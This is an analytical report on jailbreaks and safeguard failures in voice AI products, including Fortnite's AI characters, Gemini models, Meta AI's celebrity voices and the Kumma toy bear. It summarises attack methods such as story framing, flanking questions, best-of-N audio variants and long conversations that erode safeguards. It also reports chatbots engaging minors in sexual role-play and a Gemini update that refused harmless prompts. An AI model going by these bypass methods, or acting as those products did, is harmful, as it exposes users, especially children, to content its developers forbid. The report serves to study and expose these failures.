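In June 2025, Epic Games (2025) announced that it would share the technology behind Vader with people who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite. At its Unreal Fest conference, it demonstrated Mr. Buttons, a character designed only to talk players into pressing a big red button. Persson told The Verge that these creators would get the same safety tools Epic had used for Vader.

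Epic also added AI-voiced characters to Brick Life, a mode of LEGO Fortnite, but players couldn't speak to them. Within days, a clip on X appeared to show one of them, Noir, swearing in response to a dance. The game's official account denied this, saying "no swears were said". Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life* concluded that preventing players from speaking to the characters had reduced but not eliminated the risk of inappropriate remarks. If Noir did swear, it was a malfunction rather than a jailbreak, since a dance is not an attempt to get past a safeguard.

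Epic Games released the tool for creators, called "conversations", on 16 April 2026. A creator picks a character's voice and writes a prompt describing who the character is, what it knows and how it behaves. Palumbo, in *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations*, reports that as few as 20 lines are enough. According to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), the system at launch worked much as Vader had. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took in the player's audio and wrote a reply, ElevenLabs turned the reply into speech, and Epic added its own safety layers on top of the model.

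A character can also affect the game. In one of Epic's examples, a player who has reached a certain level has to convince a character that they are worthy of a tournament, and the city gates open if they succeed. The scene rewards skill at persuading a model, as a jailbreak does, but it isn't a jailbreak because the creator wants some players to get through.

### Rules for the people who write the characters

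Epic wrote Vader's instructions itself, so it only had to worry about players. With the conversations feature, thousands of strangers can write the instructions, and one of them could create a character designed to say what Epic forbids. Grok's custom characters raise a similar problem, but the user who writes one is usually the one who hears it, while a Fortnite creator writes for other people, including children.

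Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) deal with this in a new section, 1.22. Characters must follow all the existing rules for islands, and creators must not:

- design a character to give medical or mental health guidance (1.22.1)
- have a character play a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion (1.22.2)
- try to get around Epic's safety systems, which includes designing a character to bypass the content restrictions (1.22.3)

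Creators who break these rules can lose their accounts. The ban on romantic characters rules out a Fortnite version of the "DAN" boyfriend or of Grok's Ani, however mild the conversation. It's also easier to enforce than a ban on explicit language, since a reviewer can often spot a boyfriend character by reading its prompt.

Rule 1.22.3 covers only creators, and the new section provides no penalty for a player who talks a shopkeeper character into using a slur. The creator would probably not be at fault either if the prompt was innocent, but Epic would have to read the prompt to know. A creator could also write a character that is easy to corrupt, such as one that loves rude jokes but never tells them first, and Epic would find it hard to prove intent.

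In July 2026, Epic gave 36 existing Fortnite characters fixed voices and personalities, using recordings from actors who had agreed to it. Creators can't edit some of these characters at all, which prevents anyone from rewriting them as bigots, but players can still try to get them to make bigoted remarks in conversation.

### Whether the new characters have reached players

At first, creators could only test LLM conversations privately. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced when they could release them to the public. VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) reported the plan and mentioned players' earlier attempts to break Vader. Epic has since published *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*, which tells players to open the report menu and choose "Conversational AI". These instructions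 suggest that the release went ahead.

At least one game on Epic's community site seems to have offered something similar earlier. In *NEW AI CONVERSATIONS NOW AVAILABLE*, SeymourMiles announced a mode of Escape Grul where players can talk to a character called Grul, "play tricks on him, or just make him mad". The post seems to date from around May 2026, more than two months before creators in general could publish. The game's developer may have had early access or used a different system.

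No well-documented jailbreak of a conversations character had emerged by November 2026. This is only weak evidence that their safeguards are better than Vader's, because players are spread over many islands and few of the characters are famous enough for a rude remark to make the news. Vader was a single character in the main game, launched on one morning, with a voice that millions knew.

By November, Epic Games wrote in its documentation that it now hosted the language models itself, and the documentation no longer mentioned Gemini. If Epic has stopped using Google's model, it has also lost the configurable safety settings that came with it and must provide its own. But it may now be able to train the model to refuse, which it couldn't do with Vader.

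The parental control remains, and the characters still answer only in English. When a player reports a character, Epic now receives a text log of both sides of the conversation, so a reviewer who gets a report like the one about carcinogens can see how the player led up to the word. Epic keeps no transcripts of conversations that nobody reports.

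## Gemini Live and other assistants with a thin public record

Gemini Live, the voice mode Google launched in August 2024, has almost no public jailbreak record, although Google's Gemini wrote the lines that embarrassed Epic Games in Fortnite. As of mid-November 2026, no well-documented case has surfaced of a user getting Gemini Live to say something Google forbids, and none has surfaced for Microsoft's Copilot Voice either. The jailbreak record for Maya, a voice the start-up Sesame put online in early 2025, consists of one claim on X.

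The lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has jailbroken these assistants. News stories are easy to find years later, but posts on Reddit, X and TikTok often aren't, and users delete them.

Most reports that mention Gemini, voice and jailbreaks together describe something other than users jailbreaking the app. Many describe researchers sending audio files to a Gemini model through the developer interface, which lets other software use the model without the app. Others describe instructions planted by a third party. For example, SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that attackers could use incoming messages to make Gemini's voice assistant act without its user's knowledge. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had mitigated this weakness.

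### A deleted Reddit post

The closest story to a Gemini Live case comes from an anonymous British parent, who posted on a Reddit legal advice forum on 31 March 2026. The parent wrote that their 14-year-old son had had a sexually explicit exchange with Gemini Live while sharing his tablet's camera. According to the parent, Google suspended the boy's account and then those of his parents and siblings, five in all, and the family lost its email, photos and access to linked services such as banking.

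The parent's post has since disappeared, and Clubic's *Après une conversation sensible avec Google Gemini* relies on another outlet's record of it. Google contradicted the story the day after that outlet published it, saying that a suspension doesn't spread between accounts on the same device and that a ban on a child's account doesn't affect the parents. It also said it had searched its logs for a recent British case of this kind and found none, and that Gemini Live doesn't process camera feeds in the way the parent described.

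Google has an interest in denying the story, but its denial is specific and the parent is anonymous. Neither version includes anything Gemini Live said. Even if the parent's account is accurate, it doesn't show whether the assistant went along with the boy or refused, so it isn't evidence of a jailbreak.

### What researchers got from Gemini models

In *'Do as I say not as I do'*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent Gemini MP3 recordings with typed text. Their method, the "Flanking Attack", places a forbidden question among harmless ones inside a fictional scene. They ran 2,100 prompts in seven areas that Google's usage policy forbids and reported an average attack success rate of 0.81, ranging from 0.67 for misinformation to 0.93 for illegal activities.

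Most of the success came from the material added to the bare questions. The average fell to 0.57 without the harmless questions, and to 0.28 without the typed text as well. Bare questions hardly ever worked. The paper reports an average of 0.12 for them, but the seven underlying figures average about 0.06.

Gemini, the model under test, also graded the answers against Google's policy, so the score depends on its own judgment. Some of the successes are also mild. In one printed example, which would teach a robber nothing, Gemini labels a bank robbery plan as fiction, suggests studying the building's layout, and then advises the robbers to "quickly grab the valuables and escape".

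In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a 98.26% success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind Vader. They placed forbidden requests inside stories and had a speech synthesiser read the stories in tones that psychologists associate with persuasion, such as authority or warmth. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

The 98.26% figure is for one set of 520 harmful requests, after software had reworked them over 30 rounds. The paper's abstract compares it with text-only attacks, but the experiment compared two audio methods, and the older one reached 89.61% with the same 30 rounds. Without the reworking, stories in a neutral voice succeeded 84% of the time in one of the paper's tables and 88% in another. Typed stories succeeded 86% of the time, so on Gemini the fictional framing mattered far more than the voice.

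When the team had a synthetic voice ask harmful questions from another benchmark, with no story around them, Gemini complied 4.3% of the time. An urgent tone raised that to 5.6%. In a small test with human speakers, Gemini complied with 12 of 20 story-framed requests when they were typed or spoken plainly, and with 14 when the speaker sounded authoritative, a difference that could easily be chance.

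Repeated attempts can work in place of storytelling. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues had people record 159 harmful requests, then submitted up to 7,200 altered versions of each recording. This jailbroke Gemini Flash on 71% of the requests and Gemini Pro on 59%. At ten seconds each, making 7,200 attempts aloud would take 20 hours for a single request. The team also listed many other audio attacks that failed.

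*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) split its requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro between typed text and audio so that neither part looked harmful alone. Plain typed questions succeeded 0% of the time.

None of these experiments used Gemini Live. A person talking to the app doesn't attach typed text to a recording or submit thousands of variants. Google can also give the app its own instructions and filters, which tests through the developer interface don't measure. However, the researchers mostly sent single requests, and a long conversation can weaken a safeguard, as ChatGPT's Beatles duet showed.

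Google also upgraded Gemini Live from Gemini 3.1 Live to 3.5 Live in August 2026, according to TechRadar's Swedish-language article *Google har precis fixat en av de mest irriterande sakerna*. The studies make it likely that a determined user could have jailbroken Gemini Live in its first year or so, if it ran on similar models, but they aren't evidence that anyone did.

### One claim about Sesame's voices

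In late February 2025, Sesame released an online demo with two voices, Maya and Miles, that breathed, chuckled and corrected themselves mid-sentence. Brendan Iribe, who co-created the Oculus virtual reality headset, co-founded the company. BGR reported on 6 March that people were "really taking to" the demo.

Two days earlier, Freeman Jiang had posted a video on X claiming that "we jailbroke" Sesame's AI to "lie, scheme, harm a human, and plan world domination". His post listed the moments when the assistant supposedly ignored instructions, suggested deception and told a direct lie. TechSpot quoted the post and called such claims dubious. It couldn't check them because its attempts to use the demo produced only a message about limited capacity.

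The clip probably contains a friendly voice talking about taking over the world. But a conversational demo can only talk about harming someone, and a user can get such talk by asking for a story about a scheming AI. To call it a jailbreak, Jiang would have to show that Sesame had tried to prevent it. In the post as TechSpot quotes it, he doesn't explain what he told the assistant beforehand or which rule it broke.

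No public reply from Sesame to Jiang has surfaced. The July 2026 version of Sesame's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids sexually explicit content, deceptive content and attempts to bypass guardrails, and gives verbal abuse of the company's products as an example of misuse. Sesame can block outputs and slow, suspend or end a user's access. This version appeared sixteen months after the video and doesn't mention it, so it can't be read as a response.

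TechSpot quotes another complaint about Maya, which did not involve a jailbreak. Mark Hachman of PCWorld ended his conversation because the voice's hesitations and its habit of dropping to a confiding tone reminded him of a former girlfriend. Sesame had designed Maya to sound that natural.

In March 2025, Sesame also released the model behind Maya to developers. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the company acknowledged a lack of safeguards and relied on an honour system, asking people not to imitate a voice without consent or produce fake news. In a demonstration on Hugging Face's site, the released model cloned a voice in under a minute and then produced speech about elections and Russian propaganda. A shocking recording made with the released model is not evidence about the guardrails on the Maya demo.

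### Copilot Voice and an older scandal

Microsoft added a voice mode to its Copilot assistant in autumn 2024. No user jailbreak of it has become public.

Copilot's text chat caused a scandal months before the voice mode existed. In February 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reported that the company was investigating bizarre, disturbing and sometimes harmful messages. Some users had drawn out aggressive replies that hinted at a hidden, godlike personality. According to IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, Microsoft called this an exploit, not a feature, and said it had taken additional precautions. The reporter's own conversations with Copilot didn't match the users' accounts.

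Microsoft called it an exploit, attributing the replies to the users' prompts. It might well say the same about a voice clip, but it hasn't had to respond to one.

### Why so little has surfaced

A lack of press interest is a poor explanation for the scarcity of public Gemini Live jailbreaks. Android Authority covered researchers from Aim Intelligence who got Gemini 3 to build a website with instructions for making sarin and homemade explosives. Journalists have also picked up more mundane recordings of Gemini Live. A Reddit video prompted PhoneArena's *Gemini Live's Android Auto rollout is hitting a serious snag*. In the video, the assistant, running in a car, kept starting a reply, stopping to listen and starting again. The user who posted it suspected that an audio delay made Gemini Live mistake its own voice for a new command. An outlet that reports on this fault would surely report on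 Gemini Live reading out bomb instructions.

Stricter safeguards are a more plausible explanation, but the developer-interface studies are evidence against stricter safeguards in the model itself. Two of them tested the same attacks on Gemini and on GPT-4o Realtime, the developer version of the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. If Gemini's training were much stricter, the attacks would have succeeded clearly less often on it.

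| Audio attack | Study | Gemini | GPT-4o Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, neutral voice | Yu and colleagues | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Requests inside a story, neutral voice | Yu and colleagues | 84.0% | 48.1% |
| 30 rounds of reworking, persuasive voices, first benchmark | Yu and colleagues | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| The same, second benchmark | Yu and colleagues | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Up to 7,200 altered recordings | Hughes and colleagues | 71% (Flash), 59% (Pro) | 71% |

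Gemini was usually as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, and sometimes much easier. Google could have put stricter filters around the app, and no published test rules that out. Users complained about the Gemini app's filters in September 2026. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reported that an August update had made the app refuse harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. But The AI Downside is a small site that relied largely on forum posts, and the complaints weren't about Gemini Live. An update in August 2026 can't explain why so little surfaced in the two years before it.

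Gemini Live's blander persona might put people off trying to jailbreak it, but that wouldn't explain why Copilot Voice's jailbreak record is no fuller. AIM Research's *The GPT-3 Moment for Voice Is Here* described Gemini Live's speech as robotic beside Maya's. By contrast, *An AI companion for everyone*, the launch post by Microsoft AI head Suleyman, promised "a warm tone and a distinct style" for Copilot Voice. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Copilot Voice is more human-like than ChatGPT* found it more casual and natural than ChatGPT's voice, and forgot that it was a machine while discussing the nature of reality with it.

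The DAN craze didn't need a product with a lively persona either, because users created the boyfriend persona themselves. A built-in persona probably matters more for whether a clip spreads, as the Vader clips did, than for whether a jailbreak happens. People could be breaking Gemini Live fairly often and posting recordings that nobody shares.

The size of the audience is harder to judge. Windows Latest's *Microsoft's new Copilot AI Voice mode is now available for everyone* (November 2024) reported that Copilot Voice was open to free users worldwide. Price therefore didn't keep people away from it, as it may have kept some from Advanced Voice Mode. But there are no usage figures for Copilot Voice or Gemini Live, so either may still have had a small audience. Nobody has measured how playful each product's users are, either.

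Google's users also have more to lose. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Terms of Service*, a third-party summary of the company's terms, bypassing Gemini's safety filters can lead to suspension of the user's Google account and all the services tied to it. A Gmail user could lose years of email and photographs, whereas Ayrin risked losing a companion if OpenAI closed her ChatGPT account. Users worried about this have good reason not to post a recording of a successful jailbreak.

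## Tests by journalists and consumer groups: Meta AI's voices and the Kumma toy bear

Unlike private users, journalists and consumer groups test products to publish their findings, and they usually describe their methods. Two investigations in 2025 covered Meta's AI companions and Kumma, a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, both of which talk aloud. The testers did not use anything like the "DAN" prompt, but Meta and Kumma's maker both suggested that the testing had been unusual.

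### What the Journal's reporters did

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers an assistant called Meta AI and lets users build chatbots with their own personalities. People can type or talk live to them. Meta bought seven celebrity voices for the assistant, including those of the actresses Judi Dench and Kristen Bell, according to heise's *Meta AI*. The wrestler and actor John Cena also licensed his voice.

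For The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months after hearing that Meta staff were worried. They posed as users of different ages, sometimes using Instagram accounts registered as belonging to 13-year-olds or starting a conversation by stating an age and school grade.

Meta AI and many of the user-built chatbots took part in sexual role-play, including with the accounts registered to minors. Meta AI also did this in its celebrity voices. In Cena's voice, it went through a graphic scenario with a user who had identified as a 14-year-old girl. People familiar with the deals said Meta had promised the celebrities that it would keep their voices out of such conversations. The Journal did not report how many of its conversations turned sexual.

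Lisa Li's DAN stopped flirting when she told it she was 14, but Meta AI routinely worked a child's age into the story. When one tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on Cena with a 17-year-old fan, the assistant described his arrest for statutory rape. The Journal took this as a sign that the bots knew the behaviour was wrong. That may be too strong, since a language model can write an arrest scene without applying the law to itself. But the scene shows that the model could connect a character's age with a crime, so ignorance of that connection doesn't explain the failure.

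Meta AI also refused fairly often, or steered a young user towards something innocent, such as building a snowman. The reporters regularly got past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

### What Meta allowed, and what it changed

Meta banned explicit content but made an exception for romantic role-play, according to people familiar with the decision. At a 2023 hacking competition, its chatbot had misbehaved much less than its rivals' but was also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought they were playing it too safe. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. An adult who drew Meta AI into a sexual scene was therefore using it much as Meta intended, like a Grok subscriber who picks an 18+ persona.

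Meta's rules for minors are less clear. Some rule apparently existed, because one employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would violate its rules "within a few prompts" even when the user claimed to be 13. After a long campaign by staff, Meta had also stopped users registered as teenagers from using chatbots built by other users. But it left its own assistant, which could engage in sexual role-play, open to everyone aged 13 and over.

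Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the use it tested as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and referred to people who want to spend hours manipulating the company's products. The employee's note is the best evidence against his claim, because the few prompts it mentions would take only minutes.

Meta still created a version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers, and it sharply reduced explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. Some user-built characters that had posed as minors started calling themselves "ageless", though not consistently.

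These changes relied mostly on the age in the account. In the last days before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI often still played along with users who merely said they were underage. The fix would therefore have done little to protect a 13-year-old who had signed up as an adult. Testers later found the same weakness in the age checks on Grok's companions.

Disney demanded that Meta stop, because Bell's voice had talked about romantic encounters as Princess Anna from *Frozen*. In May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) wrote to Meta, citing the Journal's findings. That September, Torney (2025), speaking for Common Sense Media, told a Senate committee that chatbots including Meta AI posed unacceptable risks to children and teenagers.

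### Kumma, short conversations and long ones

The safeguards on Meta's assistant could fail within a few prompts, whereas the worst conversations with Kumma took ten minutes or more. On 13 November 2025, Murray, Cross and colleagues published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report on their tests of AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four toys, but one couldn't stay online long enough to test.

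Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker zipped inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. A child talks to it by holding down a button in the bear's paw. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model through a web page. The choices included Mistral Large, a text model, so Kumma was presumably a cascaded pipeline, whose answers FoloToy could have checked before the bear spoke.

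In short conversations, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. When asked what cocaine was, it said cocaine was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. It was more willing to discuss household dangers. When running on GPT-4o, it told the researchers where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult.

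The bear's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, which featured in much of the news coverage, came from Mistral Large. Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* also attributes the tips about knives and pills to Mistral, but Murray and colleagues got those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The error makes GPT-4o look a little better than it was.

The researchers also held conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Those that turned sexual all ran on GPT-4o. One began with the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and moved on to innocent ideas for a date. When a researcher then introduced one sexual term, Kumma explained it, asked what the user might enjoy, and suggested ideas that nobody had mentioned. In the longest conversations, with a more persistent researcher, it became more graphic and brought up further sexual themes unprompted.

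News reports often repeat that Kumma failed after ten minutes. The original tests used ten minutes to separate short conversations from long ones, so the figure is a minimum length for the long conversations, not a measurement of when Kumma failed. Murray and colleagues also cautioned that they were presenting only a sample, and that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times.

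### How a long conversation weakens a safeguard

Each time the user speaks, the app normally sends the model a single input containing the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the newest remark. The model then writes the reply that best continues that input. The instructions are nearly the whole input at first, but as the conversation grows they become a few lines above a long transcript, as happened with ChatGPT's ban on singing.

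The instructions are probably still there after an hour of conversation. At about 150 words a minute, an hour of talk comes to 9,000 words, and Ayrin's ChatGPT could take in roughly 30,000. Unless FoloToy cut old messages to save money, Kumma's model still had its instructions when it failed to follow them, but they had less influence on the reply.

The model's own answers also become part of its input. Once the bear has answered one mild question about dating, a slightly bolder one fits the conversation so far. AJ Smith's guessing game led ChatGPT into a Beatles duet by similar steps. Kumma could take some of those steps itself, because it ended its answers with a relevant question to keep the conversation going. These questions were meant to hold a child's attention, but they also encouraged the user to go further.

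A long conversation also adds evidence to the transcript about who is speaking. A system prompt may describe the user as a small child, but a researcher who talks like an adult for half an hour contradicts it. PIRG saw this in tests it published in November 2026. According to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, PIRG co-author R.J. Cross said that two toys began by treating the user as a child but lost that context as the conversation went on.

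The model's refusal training can also weaken in long conversations. In an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI made the statement after the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT at length before he died by suicide, brought a wrongful death suit. OpenAI didn't explain the degradation in that statement. One plausible reason is that developers train refusals largely on short examples, so an hour-long conversation is unlike most of what the model learned from.

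If the accumulated conversation is to blame, a toy that forgets should hold up better than one that remembers. PIRG's results mostly fit.

| Toy | What it retained | What happened in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Miko 3 (2025) | Almost nothing between prompts, or a few prompts in its chat mode | No sexual content reported |
| Curio's Grok, unrelated to xAI's (2025) | Not reported | Kept refusing off-limits subjects |
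| Kumma (2025) | The current conversation | Sexually explicit in tests of ten minutes to an hour |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny (2025 and 2026) | No long-term memory | Safeguards weakened after about 20 minutes |
| GoLabs AI Panda (2026) | Earlier conversations, even a month later | Safeguards weakened after 30 to 40 minutes |

Switching the Panda off and on again didn't restore its safeguards once they had weakened. Ayrin's boyfriend persona, by contrast, had turned chaste when she had to start a new conversation.

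The toys had different filters and probably ran on different models, so memory wasn't the only difference between them. Curio's rocket was talkative and still kept to its limits. PIRG's researchers also raised more adult subjects in the long conversations than in the short ones, so it is unclear whether length alone weakens a safeguard or the gradual change of subject is mainly responsible. Asking the same forbidden question after an hour of talking only about *Peppa Pig* would help to answer that, but Murray and colleagues describe no such comparison.

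### Off sale for a week

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its report, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said FoloToy had violated policies against using OpenAI's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18 (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*).

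FoloToy told The Register that it would stop selling Kumma, as Landymore reported for Futurism, and then withdrew its whole range. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN the company was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

Kumma was back on sale about a week later. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as voluntary, since no regulator had required it, and says the company tightened the limits on topics through a control layer on its own servers that users can't change.

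It is unclear which model the bear used after that. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* reports that Futurism saw OpenAI's GPT-5.1 listed on Kumma's settings page, but neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. FoloToy now says its toys don't depend on any single provider.

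PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed fetishes. According to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, PIRG still reported an improvement a year after its first tests. FoloToy credits its new control layer, but the company may have changed the model at the same time, and nobody outside it can tell which helped more.

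Nina Harbison of Maryland PIRG told CBS News (*Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*) that all seven toys in the 2026 tests gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects. Kumma appears to have been one of the seven, and if so, its improvement wasn't complete.

Cutting off one toy maker did little to keep OpenAI's models out of other toys. The Alilo bunny, which was marketed as using an OpenAI model according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, failed PIRG's tests a month after Kumma and again in 2026. In March 2026 PIRG counted more than 20 toys built on OpenAI's models, although ChatGPT is closed to children under 13. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, developers needed little more than an email address and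 a credit card to get access.

Retailers and lawmakers have since gone further than OpenAI. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG flagged in 2026. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that Amazon now requires approval to sell AI toys on its site, that New York has passed a five-year ban on toys with chatbots, and that California has a four-year moratorium.

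### Whether the tests were contrived

FoloToy made a milder version of Meta's objection, writing that Kumma had responded badly to "certain edge-case prompts". Some Reddit commenters suspected that PIRG had deliberately jailbroken the bear, but Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT AI teddy bear for toddlers gives dangerous answers* calls this claim unverified.

The Journal responded by comparing its methods to companies' own red-teaming and pointing out that Meta's safety staff had reached many of the same conclusions. Teresa Murray of PIRG said it took very little effort to get Kumma onto sexual subjects, according to *After a teddy bear talked about kink, AI watchdogs are warning parents*, but her own report says a child is unlikely to use the researchers' words or ask in the same way. Cross told KERO that the 2026 toys needed extended questioning.

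Some of these results were jailbreaks, even though the methods were simple. A reporter who met a refusal on a child's account and then asked Meta AI to return to the scene was deliberately defeating a safeguard. When Meta AI went along from the start, "missing safeguard" is a better description because there was no refusal to overcome. The researchers testing Kumma were jailbreaking it when they kept pressing after it had changed the subject, but the sexual themes that the bear introduced without being asked were a malfunction. OpenAI punished the developer and didn't complain about the testers.

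Meta and FoloToy have a point about frequency. Neither investigation measured how often an ordinary child would hear such things, and adults who look for failures will find more of them than children who don't. But some teenagers do want a romantic chatbot, and people who worked on Meta's personas told the Journal that the personas were used mainly for companionship. A small child who talks to a toy for twenty minutes is also using it as its maker hoped, so only the adult vocabulary in PIRG's tests was artificial.

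A child using the Panda doesn't have to supply the vocabulary. Cross warned that, because the toy remembers earlier conversations, an adult or older sibling could wear down its safeguards before a younger child picks it up.

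## What the cases share and where they differ

Nine episodes since 2024 are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. In the two tables below, "unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from coverage of the case.

| Product and launch | First public recording | Who made it | Kind of method | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's first voice mode, September 2023 | About six months later | TikTok user @stickbugss1 | A persona ("DAN") | Swearing, flirting |
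| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, 24 September 2024 | One day later | Pliny the Liberator, then AJ Smith | Unknown (Pliny), a music game (Smith) | System prompt, explicit rap, a Beatles duet |
| Grok 3's voice mode, February 2025 | The same month | Riley Goodside | Asking it to yell louder | A long scream, an insult |
| Sesame's Maya and Miles, late February 2025 | By 4 March | Freeman Jiang | Unknown | Talk of harming a human, by his account |
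| Fortnite's Darth Vader, 16 May 2025 | Within 90 minutes | Loserfruit, then GasSpares | A question with swear words in it, a word with two meanings | Swear words, a homophobic slur |
| Grok's Unhinged persona on a live stream | Unknown | stableronaldo | Probably custom instructions | Racist slurs, sexual role-play |
| Grok in Canadian Teslas, October 2025 | The same month | Farah Nasser | None | A request for nudes, by her account |
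| Meta AI's celebrity voices, launch unknown | Unknown | Wall Street Journal reporters | Stating a child's age, returning to a refused scene | Sexual role-play |
| Kumma the toy bear, launch unknown | Unknown (report in November 2025) | PIRG researchers | Long conversations | Sexual talk, where to find knives |

| Product | Where it spread | Developer's response | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
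| ChatGPT's first voice mode | TikTok, Xiaohongshu, Instagram | No public comment, possible bans | Unknown, but similar role-play continued into 2025 |
| Advanced Voice Mode | X, technology press | None known | No known fix |
| Grok 3's voice mode | X | Sold the behaviour as a feature | No fix attempted |
| Sesame's voices | X | No known reply | Unknown |
| Darth Vader | X, streams | Hotfixes, ejecting persistent players | Partly, because players found other routes |
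| Unhinged on a stream | Twitch | No known reply | Unknown |
| Grok in Teslas | TikTok | "Legacy media lies" | No known fix |
| Meta AI | The Journal's report | Limits on teenagers' accounts, less explicit celebrity audio | Partly, because users who only said they were underage still got through |
| Kumma | PIRG's report, news coverage | OpenAI cut off the toy maker, which then added controls | Mostly, in later tests |

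Gemini Live and Copilot Voice have no row because no user's recording of a break has surfaced for either.

### What the time to a first clip measures

The time between launch and first clip ranges from under 90 minutes for Vader to about six months for ChatGPT's first voice mode. These times mostly reflect how much attention each launch got, not how strong its safeguards were. The DAN prompt already existed when ChatGPT's voice mode launched, but no video of a talking DAN caught on for about six months. Vader launched on a pre-announced morning to a huge audience, and one of the first players to talk to him was a professional streamer.

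The times are also only upper limits, since a jailbreak may first happen when nobody is recording. Smith told Ars Technica in *Man tricks OpenAI's voice bot into duet of The Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby"* (2024) that he wasn't recording the first time he played his music game with ChatGPT, and that he hadn't asked it to sing along.

Smith's first duet with the voice mode was an accident, but the one he posted was a repeat, made when he already knew the game could get it to sing. The recording therefore looks more like a deliberate jailbreak than Futurism's shorter account suggests. Ars Technica also persuaded the voice mode to sing, so the weakness didn't depend on Smith's guitar.

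### Why the output is mostly rude and rarely dangerous

Most of what people recorded was swearing, sexual talk or singing. Kumma's directions for finding knives and matches were the closest to dangerous instructions, and the researchers who got them were looking for such responses.

Laboratory evidence, at least for 2024, counts against one possible explanation, that voice assistants refuse dangerous requests well. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German cybersecurity institute, tested ChatGPT's voice mode on six forbidden topics, which The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* lists as illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. GPT-4o mostly refused direct questions. But according to *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, putting the request inside a short story with a setting, a character and a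 plot raised the average attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a forbidden answer, from 0.033 to 0.778.

Difficulty probably does matter for the worst topics. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that some harmful content took about ten minutes to extract, while content on biological misuse took five hours (Davies 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). These figures come from expert testers and aren't specific to voice. Someone showing off to friends might spend ten minutes on a jailbreak but is unlikely to spend five hours.

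What people tried is harder to establish, because almost nobody publishes failed attempts. Still, speech is a poor format for dangerous instructions, because people want to reread and copy them, and quantities are easy to mishear. Speech is better suited to company, a laugh or a song, and most of the DAN users whom reporters interviewed wanted a boyfriend.

Some widely shared clips show malfunctions in which nobody broke a safeguard. In July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a TikTok creator called Husk asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that an earlier Husk video, in which ChatGPT failed to set a timer, had reached Sam Altman. Like the Vader clips, these spread because viewers get the joke in seconds and need no expertise to see that something went wrong.

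A false claim in a calm voice has none of that appeal. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 20 false claims on ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, putting each claim to the assistants in three ways. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports the results:

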